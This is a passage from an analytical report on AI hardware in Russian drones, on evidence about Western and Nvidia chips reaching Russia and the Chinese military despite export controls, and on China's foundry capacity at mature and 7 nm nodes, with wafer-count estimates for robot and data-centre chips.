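The hardware is the best-supported part of the story because of Nvidia's confirmation. Reporters saw the wreckage of two AI drones and photographed the module in each, but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering the drones by radio. They are weaker evidence that the drones chose targets, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates, like an ordinary Geran, could be just as silent.

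The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore depends mostly on the software, which only the Ukrainian side has described in public. Jackson reports that the fact-checking site Snopes reviewed the case in November 2026. Snopes found no credible evidence that the reporting was false, but gave no rating because it lacked primary evidence, meaning confirmation from Russian forces. Russia is unlikely to provide that during the war. The Ukrainian account is probably right, since investigators found similar drones before the strike and several kinds of evidence support it, but Ukraine also has an interest in publicising it.

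The crash does not show that the chip was too weak. None of the published accounts blames the computer's speed, and avoiding a building is a different task from recognising a tank. Skydio's R1 avoided trees with a 20 nm chip, though it had 13 cameras. The Molniya's software may have had no way to avoid obstacles at all, in which case a faster chip would not have prevented the crash.

### How common AI guidance is

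In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that tracks the fighting, concluded that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used AI drones on the battlefield at scale. Both were adding limited machine-learning features to new drone models. This was starting to change, as the V2U teardown and the first Geran-2 with a Jetson Orin became public that month.

Automatic lock-on has spread since then. An operator picks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it for the rest of the flight, even if it loses the radio link. Intercepted footage showed this working on fixed-wing drones such as the Molniya, according to Beskrestnov, cited by Kohanets in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss*. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026) reports, from New York Times coverage, that by January 2026 both armies had drones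 that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone.

In the most recent of these accounts, from August 2026, Meduza writes that armies had so far used machine vision at scale only in the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. Drones that choose their own targets were still experimental, and Ukraine said that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. The think tank's 2025 finding is therefore out of date for lock-on but still roughly right for target selection.

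Lock-on is the easier job for a chip because the operator has already recognised the target, and the computer only has to find the same patch of the image in each new frame. The 28 nm vision chip in DJI's Phantom 4 was enough for a similar job in 2016. If lock-on is the only kind of AI that either army uses in large numbers, the most common military use of on-board AI is also one of the least demanding.

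#### Ukraine's own drones

Ukraine is developing the same kinds of weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes partial autonomy, mainly in the air, with humans still overseeing decisions to attack. Ukrainian units have since begun to use autonomous and semi-autonomous drones that resist jamming, according to *NYT* (2026), a summary of New York Times coverage by the Belarusian news site Charter 97. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine's forces are also testing, in Russian-annexed Crimea, systems that select targets independently. Meduza reports no known deaths from those tests.

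None of these accounts names the chips, and the War & Sanctions database covers only the weapons of Russia and its partners. The missing information would be useful because Ukraine can import Jetson modules legally, and its drone makers could choose between old and new chips on price, weight and speed. If they fitted 28 nm chips to thousands of drones, that would be good evidence that mature nodes are enough for this job. Russia's choices are harder to interpret because they also depend on what its buyers can find.

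### What wreckage leaves out

A drone that hits its target usually destroys its own computer, and the S-71M carries a 250 kg warhead, so much of the best evidence comes from weapons that failed. Some of the AI drones in Zaporizhzhia exploded, but others failed to detonate and stayed largely intact. If AI-guided drones reach their targets more often than ordinary ones, for example because jamming doesn't stop them, fewer of them will fall in one piece, and counts based on wreckage will underestimate how common they are.

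Publicity has the opposite effect. Finding an Nvidia computer makes news far more often than finding a Texas Instruments chip, so investigators have a reason to examine any drone with a camera more closely and to announce what they find. Defence Intelligence used its statement on the S-71M to call for stronger sanctions.

A single find is also weak evidence of how common AI computers are in Geran-2 drones. Suppose that one drone in 100 carried an AI computer. Investigators who opened 50 randomly chosen wrecks would have a 39% chance of finding at least one such computer (1 − 0.99^50), and with 300 wrecks the chance would be 95%. Estimating the share would require the number of opened drones that had no AI computer, which the database does not include.

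Identifying AI by the Nvidia name also biases the evidence toward middle-node chips. Anyone who finds a Jetson can guess that it is there for AI, but a camera chip with a small built-in neural accelerator looks much like any other camera chip. The portal's manufacturers include HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, which makes many such camera chips, and Allwinner, whose 40 nm processor ran an early robot vacuum. The portal also lists Firefly and FriendlyELEC, which sell small computers with Chinese processors. Most of these parts probably do ordinary work. But if some Russian drones run a simple detector on a 28 nm camera chip, investigators could easily classify the chip as ordinary electronics, and the published cases of AI weapons would still all have middle-node chips.

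### Mature nodes or legal limits

The AI computers that investigators have identified are much better evidence that chips below the export limits are adequate than that old chips are adequate. Almost all are 8 nm Orin modules, and the one exception is 16 nm. Even the Orin NX in the missile is far below the limits in 3A090, so Nvidia can sell it to ordinary customers in most of the world without a licence, and resellers can pass it on.

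Performance limits do not matter for exports to Russia, because the Jetson and the oldest Texas Instruments chip both require a licence. Both reach Russia anyway. Morales (2026), in *At least 300 companies routed $108 million in Nvidia GPUs to Russia*, puts the flow of Nvidia goods at $108 million. The chips are easy to divert partly because no performance limit restricts their sale in third countries.

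The recovered parts don't show that Russia needs 8 nm chips. By the earlier estimate, an object detector on a small drone needs 2 TOPS, which a 28 nm chip can supply, and the Orin NX is rated at nearly 80 times that. Matching the ground to stored images takes more computation, and a faster missile needs quicker results, but probably not 80 times quicker. Many university laboratories pick the Jetson because most of the software already runs on it, and Russian engineers may have picked it for the same reason.

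The best evidence for the stronger claim would be a Russian drone that used a mature-node AI chip to choose its targets in combat. Nobody has published an example. Such a chip would be hard to spot, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that Russia has none. Researchers could find out by reading the software on the plain-looking camera chips as carefully as Ukrainian investigators read the software on the Jetsons.

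## Trade and procurement records from Russia and China

Wreckage shows which foreign parts Russia obtained, but not how many it bought or what it paid. Customs records list quantities and prices, though their gaps are largest for chips. Russia is the main test of what happens when governments restrict ordinary chips, because the ban on sales to Russia covers old chips as well as new ones. For China, where US performance limits apply mainly to data-centre chips, the nearest equivalent to these customs records is the armed forces' published purchase requests.

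### The Common High Priority List

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom share a Common High Priority List of the goods they most want to keep out of Russian weapons. According to BIS, the list has 50 entries, each a six-digit code from the Harmonized System, the international customs numbering scheme for goods. The governments rank the codes in four tiers and divide each of the lower two into two parts.

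| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | integrated circuits (chips) |
| 2 | wireless and satellite-navigation equipment, passive parts such as capacitors |
| 3.A | single transistors and diodes, navigation equipment, digital cameras |
| 3.B | bearings, optical parts and other mechanical components |
| 4.A | machines for making and testing electronics |
| 4.B | computer-controlled machine tools |

Chips rank highest because Russia's precision-guided weapons depend on them, Russia makes hardly any of its own, and few companies elsewhere make them.

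Nobody appears to have published the share of the listed chips that come from mature nodes, and it can't be worked out from the customs codes, which sort chips by function. The UK government describes code 8542.31 as processors and controllers, so it covers both a 90 nm motor microcontroller and a 5 nm phone processor. The mature share by number of chips is probably close to the 93% in a typical car, since weapons use a similar mix of cheap parts. The share by value could be far lower, because one Orin NX module at its $599 launch price costs as much as about 900 average car chips. However, a finished module may cross the border under a code for computers instead.

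### How far imports fell

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so researchers reconstruct its imports from two kinds of data. Mirror data are other countries' reports of their exports to Russia. Transaction data are Russian customs records of individual shipments. Researchers get these records through unofficial channels, and the records have been incomplete since 2023.

The research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics has applied both methods and got different results. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), which uses mirror data, shows that Russia's imports of listed goods dropped to well under half their earlier average right after the invasion of February 2022. Chinese sales brought a partial recovery by late 2022, but the total stayed below pre-war levels. Russia seems to have anticipated the chip shortage. Its monthly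 imports of Tier 1 goods from the Netherlands, then its main supplier, had jumped from about $20 million to $63 million in December 2021.

Six months later, KSE Institute added transaction data and revised its estimates in *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026). It found that imports in 2023 may have matched or even exceeded pre-war levels before falling in 2024. Official statistics had missed an estimated $5–6 billion of goods from Hong Kong and $6–7 billion from mainland China, and nearly all of the Chinese gap was in chips. Chips, which the governments ranked highest, are also the only category in which estimated imports have consistently exceeded pre-war levels.

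Two older studies reached similar conclusions. The institute's own January 2024 analysis of transaction data, summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, estimated that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10% below the pre-sanctions level, while imports of other components were down by about 29%. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* reports that Tier 1 shipments from China rose steadily from 2022 to the end of 2023. All of these studies probably draw on overlapping Russian records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

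Higher import totals don't necessarily mean more chips, because the institute gives the gaps in dollars, and dollar values rise when prices do. *How (and How Many) Western Chips are Getting to Russia* finds that the value of Tier 1 imports rose while their weight fell slightly. Russia's demand had also grown because its arms factories were expanding, so imports slightly above the pre-war level could still be well below what Russia would have bought without controls, though nobody can observe that figure.

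### The new suppliers

Before the war, 25–30% of Russia's listed goods came from China. The share is now 75–85% by the official figure and 50–70% by the institute's corrected estimate, depending on the month. The shift had begun by 2022. Carnegie Endowment (2023), using Russian customs data, reported that chip imports from China rose from $200 million in 2021 to well over $500 million in 2022. These included American brands such as Intel and Texas Instruments.

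Chips reached Russia by a somewhat different route from other goods. Risinger and his co-authors found that Hong Kong, a hub for re-exporting electronics, became Russia's largest supplier in Tier 1, and they think some of those goods were Western products resold at a markup. By the October estimates, actual shipments from Hong Kong in the electronics tiers were three to four times the amount in Hong Kong's official statistics.

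Western governments have shut some routes by threatening the banks and traders that use them. Risinger and colleagues report that shipments of Tier 3.A goods from India rose from $1–10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks that July, and by September the monthly figure had fallen to $7 million. S&P Global counted $13.5 million of listed exports from Turkey to Russia in the three months to August 2024, 78% less than a year earlier. The Gulf is harder to measure because the United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level trade data. An earlier investigation by the Kyiv institute put its share at about 5% in 2023.

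China, by contrast, buys so much of this equipment from Western countries and their partners that diversion to Russia would not show up in the totals, because Russia's purchases were always a nearly negligible share of those countries' exports.

Nvidia products reach Russia through many scattered sellers. TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026) reports that the Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records and found more than 300 companies selling Nvidia products to Russian buyers since the invasion. Nearly 80 of them have appeared on US or EU sanctions lists, but most made only one sale, so blacklisting them afterward achieves little.

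Yle's $108 million total is probably too low. TechSpot also reports that an Indian pharmaceutical company sent Russia 1,111 Dell servers in five months, a sale that was legal in India, and that 998 of them contained Nvidia H100 processors. The servers were worth about $300 million, nearly three times Yle's total, so a search by brand must be missing a lot.

### What Russia pays

In the July 2026 edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) divided the price per item that Russia paid by the price that other importers paid for each code and month. They capped extreme prices and weighted the results by quantity.

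In 2025, Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300%. Measured against the world market price, Russia's premium across all its suppliers stayed below 50% for most of the war. Both figures can be right because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. If China sells a part to Russia for $4 and to others for $1 while the world price is $3, Russia's premium is 300% over China's other customers and 33% over the world price.

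The Chinese premium also depends heavily on the tier. It settled near 300% in 2025 for Chinese machine tools, to which Russia has few alternatives. It was smallest for Tiers 1 and 2, which include the chips.

That result is less reliable for chips than for anything else on the list, because one code covers parts with very different prices. Suppose Russia bought 90 microcontrollers at $1 and 10 processors at $100, an average of $10.90 per chip. If every price then doubled and Russia bought 99 microcontrollers and one processor instead, the average would fall to $3.98. The statistics would show a 63% discount even though both types of chip cost twice as much. The official Hong Kong data also cover only a quarter to a third of the estimated trade in electronics, and nobody knows whether the missing shipments were more expensive.

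Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim causation or statistical significance, and they warn that the result depends heavily on method. They also note that Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. The overall premium seems to have declined in recent months.

Higher prices are still an effect of the controls, even if volumes recover. If a drone contains $1,000 of listed parts at world prices, a 50% premium adds $500 to its cost and a 300% premium adds $3,000. Most estimates put the cost of a Geran at tens of thousands of dollars, so an extra $500 would hardly matter, while an extra $3,000 would mean building somewhat fewer drones but wouldn't stop production. Delays, fakes and board redesigns also add costs, but customs data don't record them.

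### The newest figures, and the gaps in them

According to Chinese customs data reported by OSW, a Warsaw think tank, China sold Russia $1.9 billion of listed goods in the first half of 2025, about 7% less than a year earlier. S&P Global's figures for mid-2024 imply roughly the same rate, so officially recorded trade had been fairly flat for a year.

The Insider's *Covering their trail* found that Russian customs data for 2025 no longer include 180 categories of high-tech goods, mostly electronics and industrial equipment, even though the importers are still in business. So the transaction data that corrected the picture for 2023 can't do the same for 2025.

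Broader figures conflict and mostly describe other goods. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026) covers Western products that Russia lets in without the brand owner's consent, under a scheme the government has been narrowing. BOFIT's *China-Russia bilateral goods trade increased rapidly in the first half* (2026) puts Chinese exports to Russia at $61 billion in the first half of 2026, up more than 20%, but this total covers all goods and does not show how much of it was chips. Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026), in *China's Support for Russia*, put China's share of all Russian imports at close to 60%. They call China the main source of what Russia's defence industry can no longer get from the West.

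Trade records can also be wrong. TechSpot reports that customs figures showed a 95% fall in Russian imports of Intel processors in 2024, while the Russian computer maker Rikor said it had bought over 120,000 processors that year, about 30% more than in 2023. Nordsint, an investigative group, found military navigation antennas with labels for farm machinery. A fall in the official figures for a sensitive product may therefore mean only that sellers have started describing it as something else.

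### What the Chinese military asks for

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many of their purchase requests. A request shows what a unit wanted and an award notice shows which supplier won, but neither proves delivery. Secret purchases don't appear in these records.

Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have read thousands of these documents. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined requests from 2023 and 2024 for AI in command, surveillance and targeting. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including both export-controlled chips and chips that anyone in China could buy.

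McFaul and Bresnick's examples are all data-centre jobs. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics using two Chinese language models. A request that July was for a server with Nvidia H20s to run simulations. A year earlier, a unit wanted 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer whose operator could supply Nvidia V100 or A100 processors. McFaul and Bresnick say their documents can't show how much the PLA uses American chips, and many of the requests are for domestic technology.

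Counts by processor model come from *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses. WireScreen reviewed more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, and over 540 of them name a specific AI processor.

| Nvidia chip | Records that name it | Position for sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 177 | restricted since October 2022 |
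| A800 | 70 | made for China, restricted since October 2023 |
| H100 | 58 | restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 17 | made for China, restricted since October 2023 |

These figures count documents, not chips, and not all of the documents involve a breach of the rules. The A100 went on sale in 2020, so some of its 177 records may predate the controls. WireScreen dates the 70 A800 records to the year when Nvidia could still sell that chip to China. All four are server chips. An A100 can draw up to 400 W, more than the humanoid in the earlier battery examples uses for everything except its AI computer.

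The 374 sellers are a mix of ordinary computer distributors and tiny firms. The largest contract WireScreen found, worth about $55 million, went to Digital China, a listed distributor, for a cluster of 474 linked computers at the National University of Defense Technology. The military's logistics force signed a deal of about $2.8 million to rent processor time from Paratera, a Chinese computing company. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of the more than 120 Chinese companies that Nvidia names as partners had won bids to supply military-linked buyers on the Entity List, although not every deal involved Nvidia products.

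Estimates of the number of chips are much smaller than the number of documents might suggest. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by the Washington research group C4ADS, counts at least 56 restricted chips in contracts of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports Nvidia's response that the military requests concern a few dozen second-hand chips. That is probably too low, since universities and research institutes alone bought 56 in about half a year, but no public record supports a figure in the tens of thousands.

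Whether the 2022 controls reduced military buying is disputed. Datenna, another data vendor, found no significant drop in AI chip purchases in 1,617 PLA tenders since 2020. WireScreen found failed tenders and supply shortages, which it interprets as the controls making purchases harder without stopping them. Both findings could be true if units kept trying to buy chips and some waited longer or paid more. Both companies sell this kind of research, so they have some incentive to report dramatic findings, but the underlying documents are public.

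Reuters reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 from hundreds of research papers, patents and tenders. It found that the PLA and its affiliates "continue to use and look for Nvidia chips", including restricted models (Taipei Times reprint, 2025), but could not establish whether all the products described had been built. A dozen of the 2025 tenders it saw involved models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and one involved Alibaba's Qwen (BusinessWorld version).

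#### Chips for machines

Only one request in these studies is clearly for an edge chip. Neowin's *China's military reportedly tried to acquire Nvidia chips for AI servers* describes a pilot project in which the military sought a Jetson module for a 33-pound (15 kg) robot dog. The article also lists several requests for server and workstation chips, including at least eight H20s to run DeepSeek's largest model.

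Tenders are thin evidence about demand for edge chips. McFaul and Bresnick have seen requests for DJI drones and Unitree robot dogs, and a unit that orders a finished machine doesn't have to name the computer inside it. A $249 kit is also probably too cheap to need a published tender. And a sale needs no licence until the seller knows that the buyer is military, so a laboratory has little reason to leave a record of the purchase.

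### A broad ban and a narrow one

The Russian records show fairly firmly that a ban on nearly all chips disrupts trade. Direct sales from Western countries almost vanished, imports collapsed for some months, and Russia became dependent on China. How much the ban costs Russia is less certain. The best current estimate is that chip imports exceeded their pre-war value by 2023, at a markup of well under 100% according to the available price data. Controls on every node therefore did not keep ordinary chips out of Russian weapons, and their main lasting effect on chips was probably to make them more expensive and less convenient to buy.

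China's case is nearly the reverse of Russia's. The rules target expensive server chips, and tenders show that the Chinese military still seeks them and obtains at least some. Any ordinary Chinese company can still get edge chips, but the firm evidence for this comes from the text of the rules and the parts inside Unitree's robots. The procurement records offer little support because they contain only one Jetson.

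The comparison can't show what a Russian-style ban would do to China. Russia is a small customer that could turn to China, a much larger neighbour, for supplies. A broad ban on China would be harder to enforce because China buys a large share of the world's chips. China also has no larger neighbour to supply it, so the harm would depend largely on what its own factories can make.

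## Whether China can make these chips itself

Chinese factories can already make most of the chips in a robot, by number. They can also make 7 nm-class processors like those that run a robot's AI, but in much smaller quantities, and makers of phones and data-centre processors compete for the same production lines.

### Output by process node

Chip factories measure capacity in wafers a month. Newer lines use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers and older ones use 8-inch wafers. In the third quarter of 2026, SMIC, China's largest foundry, could process the equivalent of 1.117 million 8-inch wafers a month, and Hua Hong, the second largest, could process 636,000, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. SMIC's *2025 Annual Report* counts a 12-inch wafer as 2.25 8-inch ones, so these capacities are the equivalent of about 496,000 and 283,000 12-inch wafers a month.

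Those totals cover every node. Estimates for the newer nodes come from outsiders, and they disagree.

| What the figure covers | 12-inch wafers a month | Who estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm and below, early 2026 | under 20,000 | Nikkei's sources |
| 7 nm and below, end of 2025 | 45,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 nm and below, 2026 | 60,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| 7 nm and below, 2027 | 80,000 | SemiAnalysis |
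| Hua Hong's first 7 nm line, end of 2026 | several thousand | press reports |
| "Advanced" lines, probably 28/22 nm and below, end of 2027 | 150,000 to 160,000 (a target) | UBS's industry contacts |

TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) gives the Nikkei figure and a Chinese goal of 100,000 wafers within one to two years. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) made the SemiAnalysis estimates in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and called them conservative. The Hua Hong figure comes from heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

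UBS's figure of 30,000 to 50,000 wafers for 2025 is probably the capacity China's factories added that year, since the bank's note describes "capacity expansion". Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* quotes the note but treats the figure as China's existing capacity.

Nobody appears to publish a separate estimate of 14 nm capacity. A foundry can use many of the same machines for 14 nm and 7 nm, and experts cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026) say neighbouring nodes share up to 80% of their technology. SMIC can therefore probably move some capacity between the two, which would make a fixed 14 nm figure misleading.

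SMIC's newest process, N+3, also lacks its own wafer count. Calling it 5 nm-class, as people often do, is generous, because it packs in only about as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. The research group Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's next data-centre chips will use. Even so, its wires are close together. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, the Kirin 9030, which found wires as little as 32.5 nm apart. That is about 10% closer than in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which use the far more advanced 18A process. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that N+3 also lags on efficiency.

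Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is the least certain number. Patel and colleagues call SMIC's 7 nm yields poor but give no figure that outsiders can check. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip. It calculates that an 800 mm² chip would have a 12% yield at the same defect density, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a fatal flaw.

### Why mature output grows and newer nodes lag

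Chipmakers print circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a wafer. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and no Chinese factory can buy them. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. This technique, called multipatterning, lets SMIC make 7 nm chips, but each pass adds deposition, etching and alignment steps, so wafers take longer to finish and have more chances for defects. Chips at 28 nm need little or no multipatterning.

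US rules follow roughly the same divide. According to CSIS, the December 2024 controls bar China as a whole from buying deep-ultraviolet machines at or above the level of the NXT:2000i, made by the Dutch company ASML. They also restrict sales of other tools, such as ion implanters, to particular factories, partly to make multipatterning harder. Patel and colleagues note that an older ASML model, the NXT:1980, can also make 7 nm-class chips and that ASML could still sell it to China, even to some SMIC sites. BIS can't easily close that gap without also cutting off 28 nm production.

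The controls have still slowed SMIC. Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, told investors in early 2026 that the company had bought some key machines in advance but might not be able to use them that year because it had not yet obtained the supporting equipment. SMIC nonetheless expected to add capacity for about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month in 2026, which Tom's Hardware thinks will go mostly to older nodes.

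State funding and new orders also explain China's growth in mature chips. The Congressional Research Service puts announced Chinese state funding for the industry at more than $150 billion. TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs* (2026) reports that TSMC and Samsung are cutting back their older lines and that some of the orders are moving to China. Chinese foundries account for nearly 70% of the current expansion in 12-inch mature capacity.

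China made 34% of the world's mature-node chips in 2024, by TrendForce's count, and the Congressional Research Service estimates the share could pass 38% by 2030. USTR, the US trade representative's office, projects that China will make about half of the world's mature-node logic chips by 2029, but this relies on factories that companies have announced and may not finish.

In the third quarter of 2026 SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity and Hua Hong at 102.9%. These factories are profitable, so they are not simply adding unwanted subsidised capacity. Hsiao (2026) rightly notes in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that Chinese companies have not closed the gap in lithography, in high-end measuring tools or at the leading edge.

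### How many wafers a million robots need

Take an edge chip of 150 mm², somewhat larger than Huawei's phone processor. A common approximation for the number of whole chips on a wafer is

chips = πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A),

where r is the wafer's radius and A the chip's area. The second term removes the incomplete chips at the edge. With r = 150 mm, the result is 471 − 54, or 417 chips. If half of them work, a million robots need about 4,800 wafers.

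Data-centre processors need far more silicon. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two pieces of about 400 mm² each, and yield falls as pieces get larger. The table uses the standard assumption that defects fall at random, so yield is e^(−defect density × area). It shows one case where the 150 mm² chip yields 50% and another that uses Epoch AI's defect density.

| | Robot chip (one piece of 150 mm²) | Data-centre processor (two pieces of 400 mm²) |
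|---|---|---|
| Candidates per wafer | 417 | 143 |
| Yield, first case | 50% | 16% |
| Wafers per million, first case | 4,800 | 88,500 |
| Yield, Epoch AI's defect density | 68% | 35% |
| Wafers per million, Epoch AI's defect density | 3,500 | 39,500 |

A million data-centre processors therefore take 11 to 18 times as many wafers as the chips for a million robots. The real ratio is probably lower, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest.

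At Nikkei's figure of 20,000 wafers a month for SMIC, 4,800 wafers are about a week's output, or 2% of a year's. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 a month, they are less than 1% of a year's output. The roughly 17,000 humanoids that companies shipped worldwide in 2025 would have needed about 80 wafers, which SMIC could make in a few hours at either rate. The number of wafers does not limit humanoid production at anything like today's volumes.

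### What the sum leaves out

#### Other customers

SMIC was China's only 7 nm-class foundry as of August 2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) calls SMIC's 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than design skill.

Huawei alone uses a lot of this capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, including about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. By the calculation above, the 950s need 42,000 to 95,000 wafers. If Huawei also puts a 137 mm² chip in 30 million phones, it needs another 93,000 to 123,000 wafers. Together, these would take 56% to 91% of a year's output by Nikkei's estimate, but only 19% to 30% by SemiAnalysis's. If the higher estimate were right, it would be odd for fifteen companies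 to be competing for the rest, which suggests that usable capacity is closer to the lower estimate. This is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know how much the other companies order.

Robot companies probably could not outbid AI chip makers for wafers. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the better version of the Ascend 950, so one wafer yields processors worth $226,000 to $506,000. A wafer of robot chips at $200 each would bring in $42,000 to $56,000. Part of the Ascend's price covers its memory and packaging, but the gap is still wide. To get wafers, a robot chip designer would need the foundry to favor it, either by choice or under government pressure.

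#### Memory

Memory is the strongest argument that China can make these chips itself. Patel and colleagues and Epoch AI agree that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, more than of processor wafers, limits how many Ascend chips Huawei can build. Robot computers instead use LPDDR, the type of memory used in phones, and Epoch AI reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was already producing it in meaningful amounts by early 2026.

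Huawei has also started to compete for this memory supply. The cheaper version of its Ascend 950 probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, with 128 GB per processor. The 750,000 units that Huawei reportedly plans for 2026 would need 96 million GB. A million robots with 16 GB each would need 16 million GB, a sixth as much. CXMT could very likely supply enough for the robots, but at prices that data-centre demand has pushed up.

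#### Design and AI software

American companies dominate the market for the specialised software that engineers use to design chips. In May 2025 BIS told suppliers that they needed a licence to sell this software to China. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American companies. A Chinese company that moves production of its chip from TSMC to SMIC may therefore still depend on American software to design its next one.

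The software that runs AI on the finished chip is another weak point. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend processors but couldn't complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model on a robot is easier than training one. But in many laboratory tests, software made the difference between a slow robot model and a usable one, and a small robot company can't expect Huawei to send a team.

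#### Cars and very large volumes

A car chip has to work for a decade or more in heat, cold and vibration. There is no public data on how SMIC's 7 nm-class chips age under those conditions. Car and industrial chips made up 19.3% of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.9% a year earlier, and Zhao says demand for them is recovering. However, that category doesn't separate driver-assistance processors from window-motor controllers, and most of it is probably mature-node parts.

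Making chips in the volumes needed for cars and consumer gadgets would also strain China's 7 nm capacity. A hundred million 150 mm² chips a year at 50% yield would take 480,000 wafers, or 40,000 a month. That is twice Nikkei's estimate of China's total 7 nm output and two-thirds of SemiAnalysis's. A 50 mm² chip, enough for a modest camera processor, would yield about 79% at the same defect density, so a hundred million would need only about 8,000 wafers a month.

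A designer can't move the larger chip to a mature line unchanged. By the formula from *The Accelerator Wall*, the transistors on a 150 mm² chip at 7 nm would fill about 2,400 mm² at 28 nm, nearly three times the area of the largest chip a factory can make in one piece. China's abundant mature capacity is useful for robot AI only if designers accept a much simpler chip.

### Chips known to come from Chinese factories

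There is good evidence that China can make small robot parts itself. Bai Peng, who heads Hua Hong, says the company makes microcontrollers, flash memory, power-management chips and power transistors, and that supply of some of them is tight. A robot joint uses most of those parts. Nexperia's Chinese half says it now makes almost everything locally.

The evidence for the main AI chip is thin. A teardown of the Kirin 9030, a phone processor, proves that SMIC can make 7 nm-class processors in volume, and a phone processor is similar in size and function to a robot's system-on-chip. But nobody appears to have published a teardown showing that a Chinese factory made the main processor of a robot, drone or car.

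Huawei's car computer, the MDC 610, is the likeliest case of China making such a chip itself. Its chip is 7 nm, and TSMC stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020, so Huawei must be using old stock, chips from SMIC or chips obtained through someone else. The third possibility is plausible because a teardown cited by Epoch AI found TSMC processor dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading AI processor of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC despite the controls. A Chinese brand and a recent date are therefore not enough to show where a chip came from, including the R1, the 7 nm robot and car chip from the Chinese company Huixi.

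### How far edge AI depends on scarce capacity

Edge AI chips are probably the advanced AI hardware that China can most easily make for itself. SMIC's defects spoil a smaller share of small chips than of large ones, edge chips need no high-bandwidth memory, and a million of them take up a tiny share of output. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* describes Chinese data-centre designers turning to smaller pieces of silicon to get reasonable yields and large volumes, and edge chips are already small. Their lower efficiency is also tolerable, since a humanoid robot would lose some minutes of battery life and a factory arm on mains power would lose nothing important.

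That reading describes what Chinese factories can do better than what a robot company can buy this year. Chinese driving-chip designers have the money and the motive to leave TSMC, yet most are still waiting for US approval. If 7 nm capacity in China were easy to get, more of them would have moved already. Scarcity may not be the only reason they haven't, since they also face extra redesign costs and a wait on 12 nm before they qualify for 7 nm.

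Which reading matters more depends on who allocates the wafers. If Beijing told SMIC to reserve 2% of its 7 nm output for robots, robot makers would have no shortage and data centres would lose only a few chips. Without such an order, robot makers have to wait behind customers who can pay more. Zhao expects capacity to be very tight in 2027, with shortages lasting into the middle or second half of 2028.

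## Where robot AI is trained

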